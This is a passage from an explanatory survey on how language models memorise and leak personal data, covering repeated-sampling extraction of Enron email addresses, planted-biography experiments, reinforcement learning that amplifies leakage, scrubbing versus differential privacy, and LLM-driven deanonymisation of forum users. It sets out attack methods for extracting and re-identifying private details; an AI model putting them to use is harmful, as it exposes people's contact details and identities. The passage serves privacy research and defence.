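Most tests give the model one chance per string and take its most probable answer. A real attacker can try again, with different wording or with random sampling, which sometimes picks less probable tokens. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being the right address, the chance of seeing it at least once in 256 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92

This address would appear safe in a single test. Nakka and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-J, using the same 308 people. The single-attempt column gives the best result from any one version of the prompt.

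| Information in the prompt | Single attempt | Many attempts | Attempts per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Name only | 2.6% | 14.0% | 256 |
| Name, plus other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% | 440 |
| Name, plus text that preceded another person's address | 8.8% | 28.9% | 768 |
| Text that preceded this person's address | 15.6% | 39.0% | 256 |

The paper's headline fivefold increase applies to the name-only prompts. Rates for the other methods started higher and rose less. Results were similar for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version, whose rate rose from 2.6% to 10.1% with names only and from 13.6% to 35.7% with the original text. Fine-tuning on the Enron emails had a larger effect than repetition. After two passes through the emails, GPT-J produced 20.8% of the addresses from a name in one attempt and 58.1% in 256 attempts.

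These rates count a person as exposed if the right email address appears anywhere among the answers, so an attacker would still have to pick it out from many wrong ones. Nakka and colleagues suggest ranking the answers by the probability the model gives them, or checking them by hand. A spammer could skip this step and write to every address. Wrong answers would be more of an obstacle for someone seeking a phone number or home address, and could direct unwanted attention to other people.

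### What planted biographies show about cause

Tests on existing corpora cannot fully explain why a model retains one address but not another. A frequently repeated address may also be simpler, or appear in more predictable text. The Hubble experiment avoids this problem because Wei and colleagues chose at random which invented biographies to plant and how often. They planted each one 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing any matching documents from the ordinary training text. They also trained matching models without the planted text. All the planted material made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and did not harm the models' general abilities.

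Each biography gave a person's name and details such as nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation and email address. Biographies that were never planted in the training data show how well a model can guess these details. For example, even models trained on none of the biographies could often infer a person's nationality from their name, because real names and nationalities are related.

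One test compared the loss on planted biographies with the loss on those left out. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen planted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen left-out one, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Chance would give 0.50.

| Copies planted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
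| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of copies was random, so repetition must have caused the increase. The test detects whether training on a biography left a trace in the model, which is easier than extracting a detail of the biography. Extraction depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. With just 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included most of the biography, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name.

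The models reproduced email addresses with high accuracy under every kind of prompt, but they could reproduce a person's long random identifier when given the preceding text and not when given the name alone. A single leakage rate for "personal information" can therefore hide large differences, as it does in the Pythia results.

Hubble's results suggest that memorisation can be reduced without removing personal data, by diluting the data in more text and placing it early in training. Wei and colleagues tracked models during training and found that retention rose while the models were still being trained on the copies and fell once the copies stopped.

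Both methods are harder to use on real personal data. Dilution works only if the extra text does not contain more copies of the same details, and a larger web crawl often will. A developer has to find personal data before placing it early in training, and could simply mask an email address once they found it. The timing results come only from 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what the models memorised, so a stronger attack might extract details that seem forgotten.

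### Deduplication

The more practical way to reduce repetition is deduplication, which removes repeated documents or passages before training. Wei and colleagues recommend it alongside dilution. In the 8-billion-parameter model, cutting 16 copies of a biography to one would reduce the detection score from 0.90 to 0.54, only slightly better than chance. Deduplication also works without a detector for personal information, so it can protect names and descriptions that scrubbing misses. If a regional federation reprints the Tarnbeck notice word for word, deduplication removes one of the copies, including its remark about the blind piano tuner.

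Deduplication works less well when the same detail appears in different documents. Ilona's email address might also be in the club's minutes, a fixture list and a newsletter. Deduplication would keep all three because none of them duplicates the notice, but an email regex could mask the address in each.

Rewording does not prevent memorisation either. Wei and colleagues trained more models on biographies that a language model had rephrased differently for each copy. Given the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right detail from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only a name, the model trained on rephrased biographies did better than the one trained on exact copies if the biographies had been repeated many times. Varied wording seems to teach a model the fact about the person rather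 than one fixed passage. Someone whose details appear in many differently worded articles could therefore be more exposed to a stranger who knows only their name.

### How later training can increase leakage

A test of a finished model may also underestimate what later training could bring out. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, took three assistant models and trained them on 1,052 short factual questions, none of which involved an email address. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and makes the better ones more likely. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. The size and direction of each adjustment depended on

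advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The researchers asked each model for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees before and after this training. They had excluded addresses that followed any of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname. They also asked each model to list any Enron addresses it knew.

| Model | Addresses found from names, before | After | Real addresses listed, before | After |
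|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek's rate rose from 15.5% to 37%. Its refusal rate stayed at 8.8%, so the increase did not come from refusing less often. The share of listed addresses that were real also stayed the same, at 82%. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the models already contained the addresses and that the training made those addresses easier to retrieve. They present the result partly as an answer to Luo and colleagues, because the request for a list contains no name from which a model could build an address.

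This is good evidence that assistant models can hold more personal data than they normally reveal, but the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers compared each original model with the version that leaked most during training, which exaggerates the increase. To check for guessing, they asked for 100 invented addresses, and the models produced none. But those addresses combined part of a name with an arbitrary two-digit number, so hardly any model could have guessed them. The list of excluded address patterns also omits some regular ones, such as a first initial and a dot before the surname.

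Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal information, but one example in the paper is a question about a named person's date of birth. Rewarding a model for recalling a birthday from a name is fairly close to training it to recall an email address from a name. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with questions about chemistry or geography. The test addresses also all come from Enron, whose emails researchers have copied and studied for two decades, so they may appear in the pretraining data far more often than an ordinary person's address.

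The result still matters for developers who release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. A developer might release a model after finding that it rarely gives out addresses, and someone else could then make it leak more by training it on factual questions. Refusal training and output filters leave memorised addresses in the weights, while scrubbing before pretraining keeps out the addresses it catches, so later training cannot recover them.

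## Leakage from models trained with and without scrubbing

The most direct test of scrubbing is to train one model on scrubbed text and another on the same text unscrubbed, then try to extract personal details from both. Researchers have mostly done this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small collection of documents, which takes far less compute than pretraining two models.

### Names in court cases

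Lukas and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019. They fine-tuned the models separately on Enron emails, Yelp reviews of healthcare providers, and 118,161 passages from European Court of Human Rights cases. Their scrubber combined flair with Presidio and looked for 21 types of information, including names, dates and sums of money.

The researchers measured three kinds of leakage, which differ in what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training text and collects names from whatever the model writes. In reconstruction, the attacker has a scrubbed sentence from the training text and tries to recover a masked name. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right name. They ignored any name that GPT-2 could already supply before fine-tuning.

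They also trained some models with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch. DP-SGD first shortens each example's gradient g to a maximum length C and then adds random noise:

average gradient = (1/B) × [sum over examples of g × min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise]

B is the number of examples in the batch. An unfamiliar phone number produces a large gradient, so the cap limits its influence and the noise obscures what remains. The method guarantees that, for any outcome,

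P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Lukas and colleagues used an ε of 8 and a δ of about 0.00001. An attacker might have a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing the last seven digits of someone's phone number from a model that never trained on it. At these settings, training on one example containing the number could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 3,200, though real attacks usually achieve much less.

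The table shows the results for names in the court cases, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

| Measure | Undefended | DP-SGD | Scrubbed | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on unseen text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Extraction: share of names found | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
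| Reconstruction: correct names | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference: correct out of 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Telling training sentences from unseen ones (chance = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing appears to have stopped the leakage of names completely, since an attacker picking from the list at random would also get 1%. However, the researchers used the same kind of detector to scrub the text and to count the leaks. A name the detector missed stayed in the training text, and if the model repeated it, the test would usually not have counted it. The detector found about 75,000 mentions of names in the court cases. If its recall was 97%, a figure the paper quotes for names in medical notes, about 2,300 more mentions stayed in the text.

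Most of the increase in perplexity from 9 to 16 seems to come from the scrubbed model being unable to predict names rather than from worse English, because the undefended model's perplexity rose to 14 when the researchers masked the personal information in its output.

The DP-SGD models leaked a few names because DP-SGD's guarantee covers one record at a time, and the average name appeared nearly five times in the court cases. Undefended models sometimes leaked names that occurred only once, but the DP-SGD models never did. On the Enron emails, the DP-SGD model leaked no real phone numbers but did leak some email addresses, which usually resemble their owners' names.

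For the scrubbed model, the last row of the table shows that an attacker given one sentence from the training text and one from elsewhere could pick out the training sentence 82% of the time. The model had therefore retained something about the training sentences, even though the names had been removed.

### Invented patients and invented drugs

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues later tested what a scrubbed model retains by planting secrets they could look for directly (*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, October 2026). They generated 5,000 synthetic patient records, each giving a name, address, social security number and date of birth, followed by the patient's medical problems and medications. They added 100 canary records in the same format, each for an invented patient whose medication list ended with an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib". Twenty canaries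 appeared once, and further groups of 20 appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in six ways:

- direct fine-tuning on the unchanged records;
- scrubbing with Privacy Filter, which replaced the identifiers it detected with placeholders;
- DP-SGD, with an ε of 8;
- Goldfish, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss (Apertus's developers left out 2%);
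- rewriting, in which a language model paraphrased each record and kept every medical fact;
- privacy-aware rewriting, in which the language model also replaced rare or distinctive details with plausible invented ones.

The two models without any fine-tuning served as a reference.

Zhao and colleagues measured leakage with two kinds of perplexity. For verbatim perplexity, they gave the model the original record up to the invented drug and calculated the perplexity of the drug's name. For semantic perplexity, they asked a question that named the patient and gave the drug's first letter. Lower perplexity means more leakage on both measures. They also measured how useful the models were by calculating perplexity on complete unseen records and on each record's last medication, where lower perplexity is better.

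Perplexity can make large differences in leakage look small. If a drug's name has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and the chance of producing the whole name is 3%. At a probability of 0.9 per token, perplexity falls only to 1.1, but the chance rises to 59%. The researchers therefore also reported that chance, along with a measure called exposure. To calculate exposure, they ranked the real canary drug by probability against 6,300 other invented names that were not in the training data:

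exposure = log₂(6,301) − log₂(rank of the planted name)

The maximum is 12.62, when the planted name ranks first, and random ranking averages about 1.44.

| Training method | Exposure: Qwen | Exposure: gpt-oss | Ranked first: Qwen | Ranked first: gpt-oss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
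| Goldfish | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 4.91 | 30% | 7% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbed models leaked the drugs about as much as unscrubbed ones. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen had a 16% chance of producing a drug from a canary that appeared once, and a 99% chance for one that appeared 64 times. With scrubbing, the chances were 7% and 94%. The larger gpt-oss model needed more repetition to leak them. After direct fine-tuning, its chance rose from about 1 in 37,000 for a canary that appeared once to 69% for one that appeared 64 times. DP-SGD kept the chance below 1 in 100 billion however often a canary appeared.

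### What the drug names show

Privacy Filter has no category for medications, and people don't normally call a drug's name an identifier, so the result does not mean that the filter failed. In the one scrubbed record that Zhao and colleagues show, the filter replaced the patient's name, address and social security number. It left the date of birth, although private dates are one of its categories, and the patient's sex. Date of birth, sex and postal code together single out most Americans, and the filter removed only the postal code, as part of the address.

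The experiment therefore shows that removing identifiers does not stop a model from memorising other facts in the same record. This exposes a patient only if someone can connect those facts to them. The verbatim test supplies nearly the whole original record, so an attacker who could run it would already know most of the patient's medical history. If the filter removed a patient's name from every copy, the scrubbed text contained nothing that linked the name to the drug.

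The semantic test names the patient, but a low perplexity would not prove that the model had linked the patient to the drug. The training text contained only 100 invented drugs, and the question gives the drug's first letter, so a model that had learned the list could assign the right drug a high probability without having linked it to the patient. Researchers could check this by asking the same question with another patient's name and seeing whether the drug's probability falls.

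The leakage rates are unlikely to apply to pretraining. Copies of the canaries made up 32% of the training records, and the models were trained on every record twice. In the Hubble experiment, all the planted material together made up at most 0.08% of the training text. Invented drug names may also be easier to extract than real facts. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated an earlier fine-tuning experiment during pretraining and also found that canaries made of rare tokens leaked most. The similarity between scrubbed and unscrubbed models should carry over better, because a model of any size has the same opportunity to learn a fact that the filter leaves in the text.

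The study used one random seed, so small differences between methods mean little. Each level of repetition also used different canaries, and some drug names were harder to predict than others even before fine-tuning.

### Could placeholders increase leakage?

On gpt-oss, the scrubbed model ranked slightly worse for privacy than the directly fine-tuned one when Zhao and colleagues combined their two leakage measures. They suggest that uniform placeholders may make the rest of the text easier to learn. Unfamiliar names, addresses and social security numbers produce large losses, but once they are scrubbed, the model soon learns to expect the same few tags in the same places. More of the remaining loss then comes from details such as the invented drug, so training might concentrate on those.

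The evidence for this explanation is weak. Zhao and colleagues say that the pattern was not consistent across their experiments, and a tiny difference can move a result a whole place in a ranking. Measured by exposure, the scrubbed gpt-oss model leaked slightly less than the unscrubbed one, with 68% of drugs ranked first compared with 73%. The scrubbed Qwen model was also less likely to produce a drug it had seen in only one record. A better test would compare placeholders with realistic pseudonyms, which remove the same identifiers but keep the header hard to predict, and would repeat each run with several seeds.

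Even if the effect is real, it would probably be smaller in web text. Every medical record in the experiment began with the same kind of header, while web pages mention names and addresses in many different places. Placeholders are also rare in scrubbed web text such as Dolma, so most passages would not change.

### Why rewriting did better

Privacy-aware rewriting worked mainly by removing the secret from the training text. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave the patient a new name, address and date of birth, and replaced the invented drug with a real one, imatinib. Models trained on the rewritten records predicted unseen records nearly as well as the directly fine-tuned models did, whereas DP-SGD made these predictions substantially worse.

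The method depends on the rewriter detecting distinctive details. When Qwen3.5-4B did the rewriting, the fine-tuned Qwen model still ranked 24% of the planted drugs first, compared with 5% when GPT-5.5 did it. Later GPT-5 models generally protected privacy better, but giving a rewriter more time to reason did not reliably help. The test may also have been easy for a strong rewriter, which could recognise that the planted drugs do not exist. It might be harder to detect that a real, unremarkable fact identifies someone, such as the occupation of a blind piano tuner in a small town.

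Plain rewriting kept the medical facts but still reduced leakage, perhaps partly because the exposure test uses the original record's wording, which was not in the paraphrased training data. But in the Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues found that paraphrasing could make often-repeated biographies easier to recover from a name alone. Paraphrasing web pages without removing personal details may therefore not protect the people in them.

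Rewriting a whole pretraining corpus would also take much more processor time than scanning it. A 12-billion-parameter rewriter that reads every document and writes a new one of the same length would need about as much computing as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the corpus. That is twice what a 12-billion-parameter detector would need. Generating text also tends to use processors less efficiently than training does.

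Zhao and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict leakage by comparing the original and rewritten records. Its privacy scores correlated strongly with the measured leakage (rank correlation 0.89), but the rewrites it rated higher for quality tended to produce less capable models (−0.64). A developer could use the privacy scores to compare rewriters before training, but would still have to train a model to find out how useful the text was.

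### Identifying people from what remains

Facts left in scrubbed text become more dangerous if someone can work out whom they describe. Language models make this much easier. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled personal traits that people could infer from the comments, such as location, age and income. GPT-4 got 85.5% of the labels right. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

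The researchers then anonymised the comments with a commercial Microsoft tool, which removed every place, person, organisation, date, age and number it detected with moderate confidence. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The table shows its accuracy on all the traits the tool was supposed to hide, grouped by how hard people found them to infer.

| Difficulty for people | Original comments | Anonymised comments |
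|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Anonymisation helped most when the comments stated the trait outright. It also helped at level 4, because the tool could remove details that people often had to look up, such as the name of a local event. The percentages at level 5 imply only 13 items, so the fall there comes from a single answer. The researchers judged the labels themselves, and the commenters did not confirm them. Even so, the tool removed much more than FineWeb's regexes do, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4.

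Later work has gone from inferring traits to identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

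These users had made no effort to hide, so the success rate for people who want to stay anonymous is probably lower. A test on redacted text gives some idea of that rate. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 who discussed past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, though they could not fully confirm these matches.

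Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that routine details in sanitised datasets, such as social activities, could reveal a person's age or history of substance use. Differential privacy reduced the risk but made the text much less useful. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) proposes trying to re-identify a document automatically before releasing it, so that a developer can remove more information if the attempt succeeds.

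All these attacks start with text the attacker already has, so they apply directly to published training sets such as FineWeb, which anyone can search. If a company keeps its training text secret, an attacker would first have to extract a passage from the model and then identify the person in it. If a model trained on the scrubbed Tarnbeck notice repeated the sentence about the only blind piano tuner in town, the attacker would need to ask only one neighbour to identify the tuner.

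A model may also learn such connections itself during training. In Hubble's chat-log test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 64 copies of the chats, then had to pick the username that matched a personality from ten options. At best, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Scrubbing the usernames would remove this link, but not the clues in what people wrote.

### Evidence from pretraining

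Two pretraining studies come close to comparing models trained with and without scrubbing. Cohen and colleagues trained the Knowledgeless models on matched text with and without names, but measured what the models knew rather than what they leaked. Hubble measured leakage, but compared models trained with and without planted biographies. The models trained without the biographies show what perfect removal would achieve, so the comparison gives an upper limit on the benefit of scrubbing.

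Hubble's results also suggest that scrubbing could weaken memorisation considerably even when it misses some copies. If 64 documents contain the same biography and a filter removes it from nine in ten of them, about six copies remain. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, this would probably lower Hubble's detection score from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.90. But detectors do not miss names at random. If the filter fails to recognise an unusual name in one document, it may well fail in all 64, and that person would get no benefit.

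The evidence for DP-SGD is better at this scale. For *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model entirely with differential privacy, using the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2. They ran the usual split-passage test on about a million training passages and found none memorised, which suggests a rate below about 3 in a million. The ordinary Gemma models all reproduced detectable amounts of training text. Google had filtered "certain personal information" out of the data for both VaultGemma and Gemma 2, so filtering alone did not stop Gemma 2 from memorising training text. The researchers did not report results for personal details separately.

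VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2, but it covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a phone number appears in several sequences, ε grows in proportion to their number. An attacker with a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing the number would have at most about a 1 in 1.35 million chance if one sequence contained it, and 1 in 25,000 if three did. With ten sequences, the guarantee would set no useful limit, though the model might still be hard to attack in practice. Scrubbing works well on information repeated like this, because a regex can remove an email address from every page that gives it in the usual form.

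This protection came with a large loss of capability. VaultGemma answered 11% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size that also had a newer design and training method. VaultGemma's developers compare its overall performance to that of models from about five years earlier. Training also took about 53 trillion tokens' worth of examples, or roughly four passes through the data, because DP-SGD needs very large batches to average out the noise.

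VaultGemma also makes more factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of accurate factual statements in several models' writing about subjects from Wikipedia. VaultGemma averaged 22.0%, compared with 26.6% for Gemma 3 1B and 28.7% for Gemma 2 2B, which used the same training mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. So DP-SGD, like masking names, can reduce a model's factual knowledge. The loss is harder to limit to personal information than with masking, because the noise affects rare facts about poets as well as rare phone numbers.

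### Other ways to reduce memorisation

Developers who fine-tune a model on private records can also reduce leakage by training for less time. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that memorisation kept rising after a model stopped improving on unseen text, up to about ten times as many passes through the data as it took to reach that point. Stopping when the model did best on unseen text removed much of the leakage, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable strings, and personal details are often of this kind. Early stopping also helps less in pretraining, where models usually see most documents only a few times.

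Their own method divides the records into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. While the main model trains on the other half, the program calculates for each token

advantage = log P(token, main model) − log P(token, reference model)

and penalises any advantage above a threshold. Both models can learn how a diagnosis follows from symptoms, but only the main model has seen a particular patient's identifier. The method therefore needs no detector for personal information. On student essays and clinical cases, it brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of performance, while differential privacy gave up most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The main drawbacks are the need for a second model and the fact that the main one trains on only half the records.

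Other methods try to remove information after training. Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, reset half the neurons in a model's last layer and then retrained it without training it to predict terms on a list. After one pass through the data, the model repeated far fewer of the listed terms. They also applied the method to models fine-tuned on pseudonymised medical records, which still contained indirect identifiers. Someone still has to list the terms to forget, so the method depends on detection, as scrubbing does. Retraining from scratch without a person's data avoids that problem only for that person, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines how this affects others.

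*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these remedies on financial texts and German medical records. On hospital discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced one broad measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the most of any method, but its results varied greatly between runs. Unlearning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour masked text over the original, gave more consistent results and better resisted repeated attempts to extract names. Neither guarantees that the names are gone, and later training might make them easier to retrieve, as it did with the Enron addresses.

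The table compares the remedies. The costs come mostly from fine-tuning experiments, except for DP-SGD, which Google has also tested in pretraining.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Identifiers that the detector finds, on every page where it finds them | Lost knowledge about named people, if it masks names | No |
| Plain rewriting | Exact wording, but not reliably the facts | A language model must rewrite every document | No |
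| Privacy-aware rewriting | Identifiers and other distinctive facts that the rewriter notices | The same, plus invented facts in the training text | No |
| DP-SGD | Anything in a single training example, with weaker protection for repeated details | Less knowledge, more factual errors and much more computing | Yes, for one example |
| Goldfish | Some tokens in each passage, which makes exact recitation harder | Little loss of performance, but weak protection in Zhao and colleagues' test | No |
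| Early stopping | Details that the model would learn only with further passes | Almost none, but it helps least with rare strings | No |
| Penalty based on a reference model | Details that only the main model's half of the data contains | A second model, and half the data for the main one | No |
| Unlearning | Terms or passages that someone has identified | Further training and possible damage to other abilities | No |
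| Preference training | Personal details in the model's answers | Suitable training examples, with results that depend on their quality | No |

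## How removing one person's data affects another's exposure

How easily a model gives out one person's email address depends partly on the other addresses in its training data. Scrubbing and opt-outs can therefore raise or lower the risk for people whose details stay in the data.

### Removing leaked addresses and training again

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the result. Each address occurred exactly once, so repetition could not explain why the model leaked some addresses and not others. Before fine-tuning, the model produced none of them in the same test.

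The researchers tested the fine-tuned model with 25,000 ten-token openings taken at random from web pages. The model continued each opening for 256 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers used a regex to search the output for addresses from the training text. They then deleted the leaked addresses, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text, and repeated the test with the same openings. The new model leaked addresses that the first one had not. When the researchers removed those too, still more leaked, and the leaks stopped only after four rounds of removal. Other openings or random sampling might have revealed more addresses.

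Any address that the second model leaked had to be new, because Borkar and colleagues had deleted all the ones leaked earlier. To test whether removal exposed more addresses than retraining alone would have, they trained five more models as a control for chance. The models trained after removal always revealed more distinct addresses than these controls did. The same was true when the researchers removed a random tenth of the addresses instead of the leaked ones.

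This control may not be strict enough. The five models appear to have shared the same data order and starting weights, so they would have differed only through tiny variations in the processors' arithmetic. Removing addresses probably also shifted the surrounding text, because the training program joined all the passages and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens. Deleting harmless strings of the same length would show how much this shift matters.

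Borkar and colleagues think the newly leaked addresses were close to being extractable from the start. These addresses were about as predictable to the first fine-tuned model as the ones it leaked, and more predictable than those no model ever leaked.

An address could cross this threshold without becoming any more probable. Suppose that at some point in its output the model gives another person's address a probability of 0.30 and Ilona Marwick's 0.25. If the model always takes the most probable option, it will write the other person's address every time. If the developer removes that address and retrains the model, Ilona's may become the most probable, even if its probability is still 0.25. An attacker using random sampling could have seen her address about a quarter of the time before the removal. Some of the new leaks may therefore reflect how the test chose tokens rather than a real increase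 in risk. Elsewhere in the study, random sampling found up to 800 times as many addresses as always taking the most probable token.

### The onion effect in image classifiers

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of a set of 50,000 images and calculated how easy each image was to detect. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, mostly unusual or mislabelled ones, and trained new models on the rest.

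The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures from outside the training data. At this setting, it detected 1.5% of all the training pictures before the removal, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. If removing the other 5,000 had not changed the exposure of those that remained, the detection rate would have fallen to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%. The table applies these rates to the whole collection.

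| Pictures | Detected before removal | Expected after | Actual after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 most exposed | 705 | – | – |
| Other 45,000 | 45 | 45 | 270 |
| Total | 750 | 45 | 270 |

Removal reduced the total by nearly two-thirds but made the remaining pictures six times as easy to detect. This is called the "onion effect" because removing the outer layer of records exposes a new one.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including measurement noise, duplicate pictures and the smaller training set. They also tested whether removing the unusual pictures had freed capacity for the model to memorise others. They replaced the 5,000 pictures with unrelated, randomly labelled ones, which should have used up any spare capacity, but the remaining original pictures were still just as exposed.

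Their preferred explanation is that unusual pictures make one another harder to detect. The attack measures how much the model's confidence depends on having trained on a particular picture. If the training data contains several similar unusual pictures, removing one makes little difference, so the attack has trouble detecting it. Removing the others makes it easier to detect. For each of ten pictures whose exposure rose sharply, removing 25 influential pictures produced more than half of the increase caused by removing all 5,000.

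Removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect on exposure, but Borkar and colleagues found new leaks even after random removals. The two studies used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but the difference is another reason to repeat the language-model experiment with a stricter control.

### Adding more addresses

Borkar and colleagues also tested the effect of adding addresses. They built ten training sets containing from 10% to 100% of the addresses, each including everything in the smaller ones, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. This time they generated text by sampling each token from the 40 most probable. The model trained on half the addresses leaked 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283. Doubling the number of addresses therefore raised the number of leaks about fivefold and made the average address about 2.5 times as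 likely to leak.

Addresses that were already in the smaller sets also became easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger training set, the model trained on more data leaked more of the addresses found in both sets. The researchers calculate odds of less than 1 in 100 million that this happened by chance. The true odds are less extreme, because the 45 comparisons reuse the same ten models and so are not independent.

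A likely reason for the increase is that a model trained on text full of addresses writes more of them, even after an unrelated opening. Each address it writes is another chance to reproduce a real one from the training data. When the models always chose the most probable token, leakage still rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses.

### Later text that exposes an earlier address

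A model can also begin to leak an address long after training on it. Borkar and colleagues saved checkpoints during a single training run. They found that the model did not produce some addresses at the first checkpoint after training on them but did produce them later, without having trained on them again. They call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses.

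For example, a model might train on the invented address ilona.marwick@tarnbeckchess.example without being able to reproduce it. Training later on another invented address, ilona.marsden@riverclub.example, could make the model more likely to write "ilona.mar", from which it could complete the earlier address.

To see whether these leaks were inevitable, the researchers repeated the later training with fresh text, seven times for each of four of the addresses. The addresses became extractable in about 36% of the runs. The leaks were therefore not inevitable, but they did not depend on one particular batch of text either.

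The researchers then removed text that might have contributed to the assisted memorisation of 177 addresses. They deleted later passages that contained the names in those addresses and repeated that stage of training, after which only 10 of the addresses were still extractable.

Some of the 167 would probably have disappeared after any change to the text. If the 36% rate, which comes from only four addresses, applied to all 177, about 63 would have remained extractable with fresh text. Only 10 did, so overlapping names clearly matter, but they may not explain every case.

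The model may also have guessed some addresses instead of recalling them. Researchers could check this by counting how often it produced real Enron addresses that they had left out of its training data. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for recall, because later fine-tuning made other people's addresses easier to recover, but not in a model that had never trained on them. Training can increase leakage even without overlapping text, as Zhang and Mireshghallah found when they trained models on factual questions.

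### How far the results carry over to pretraining

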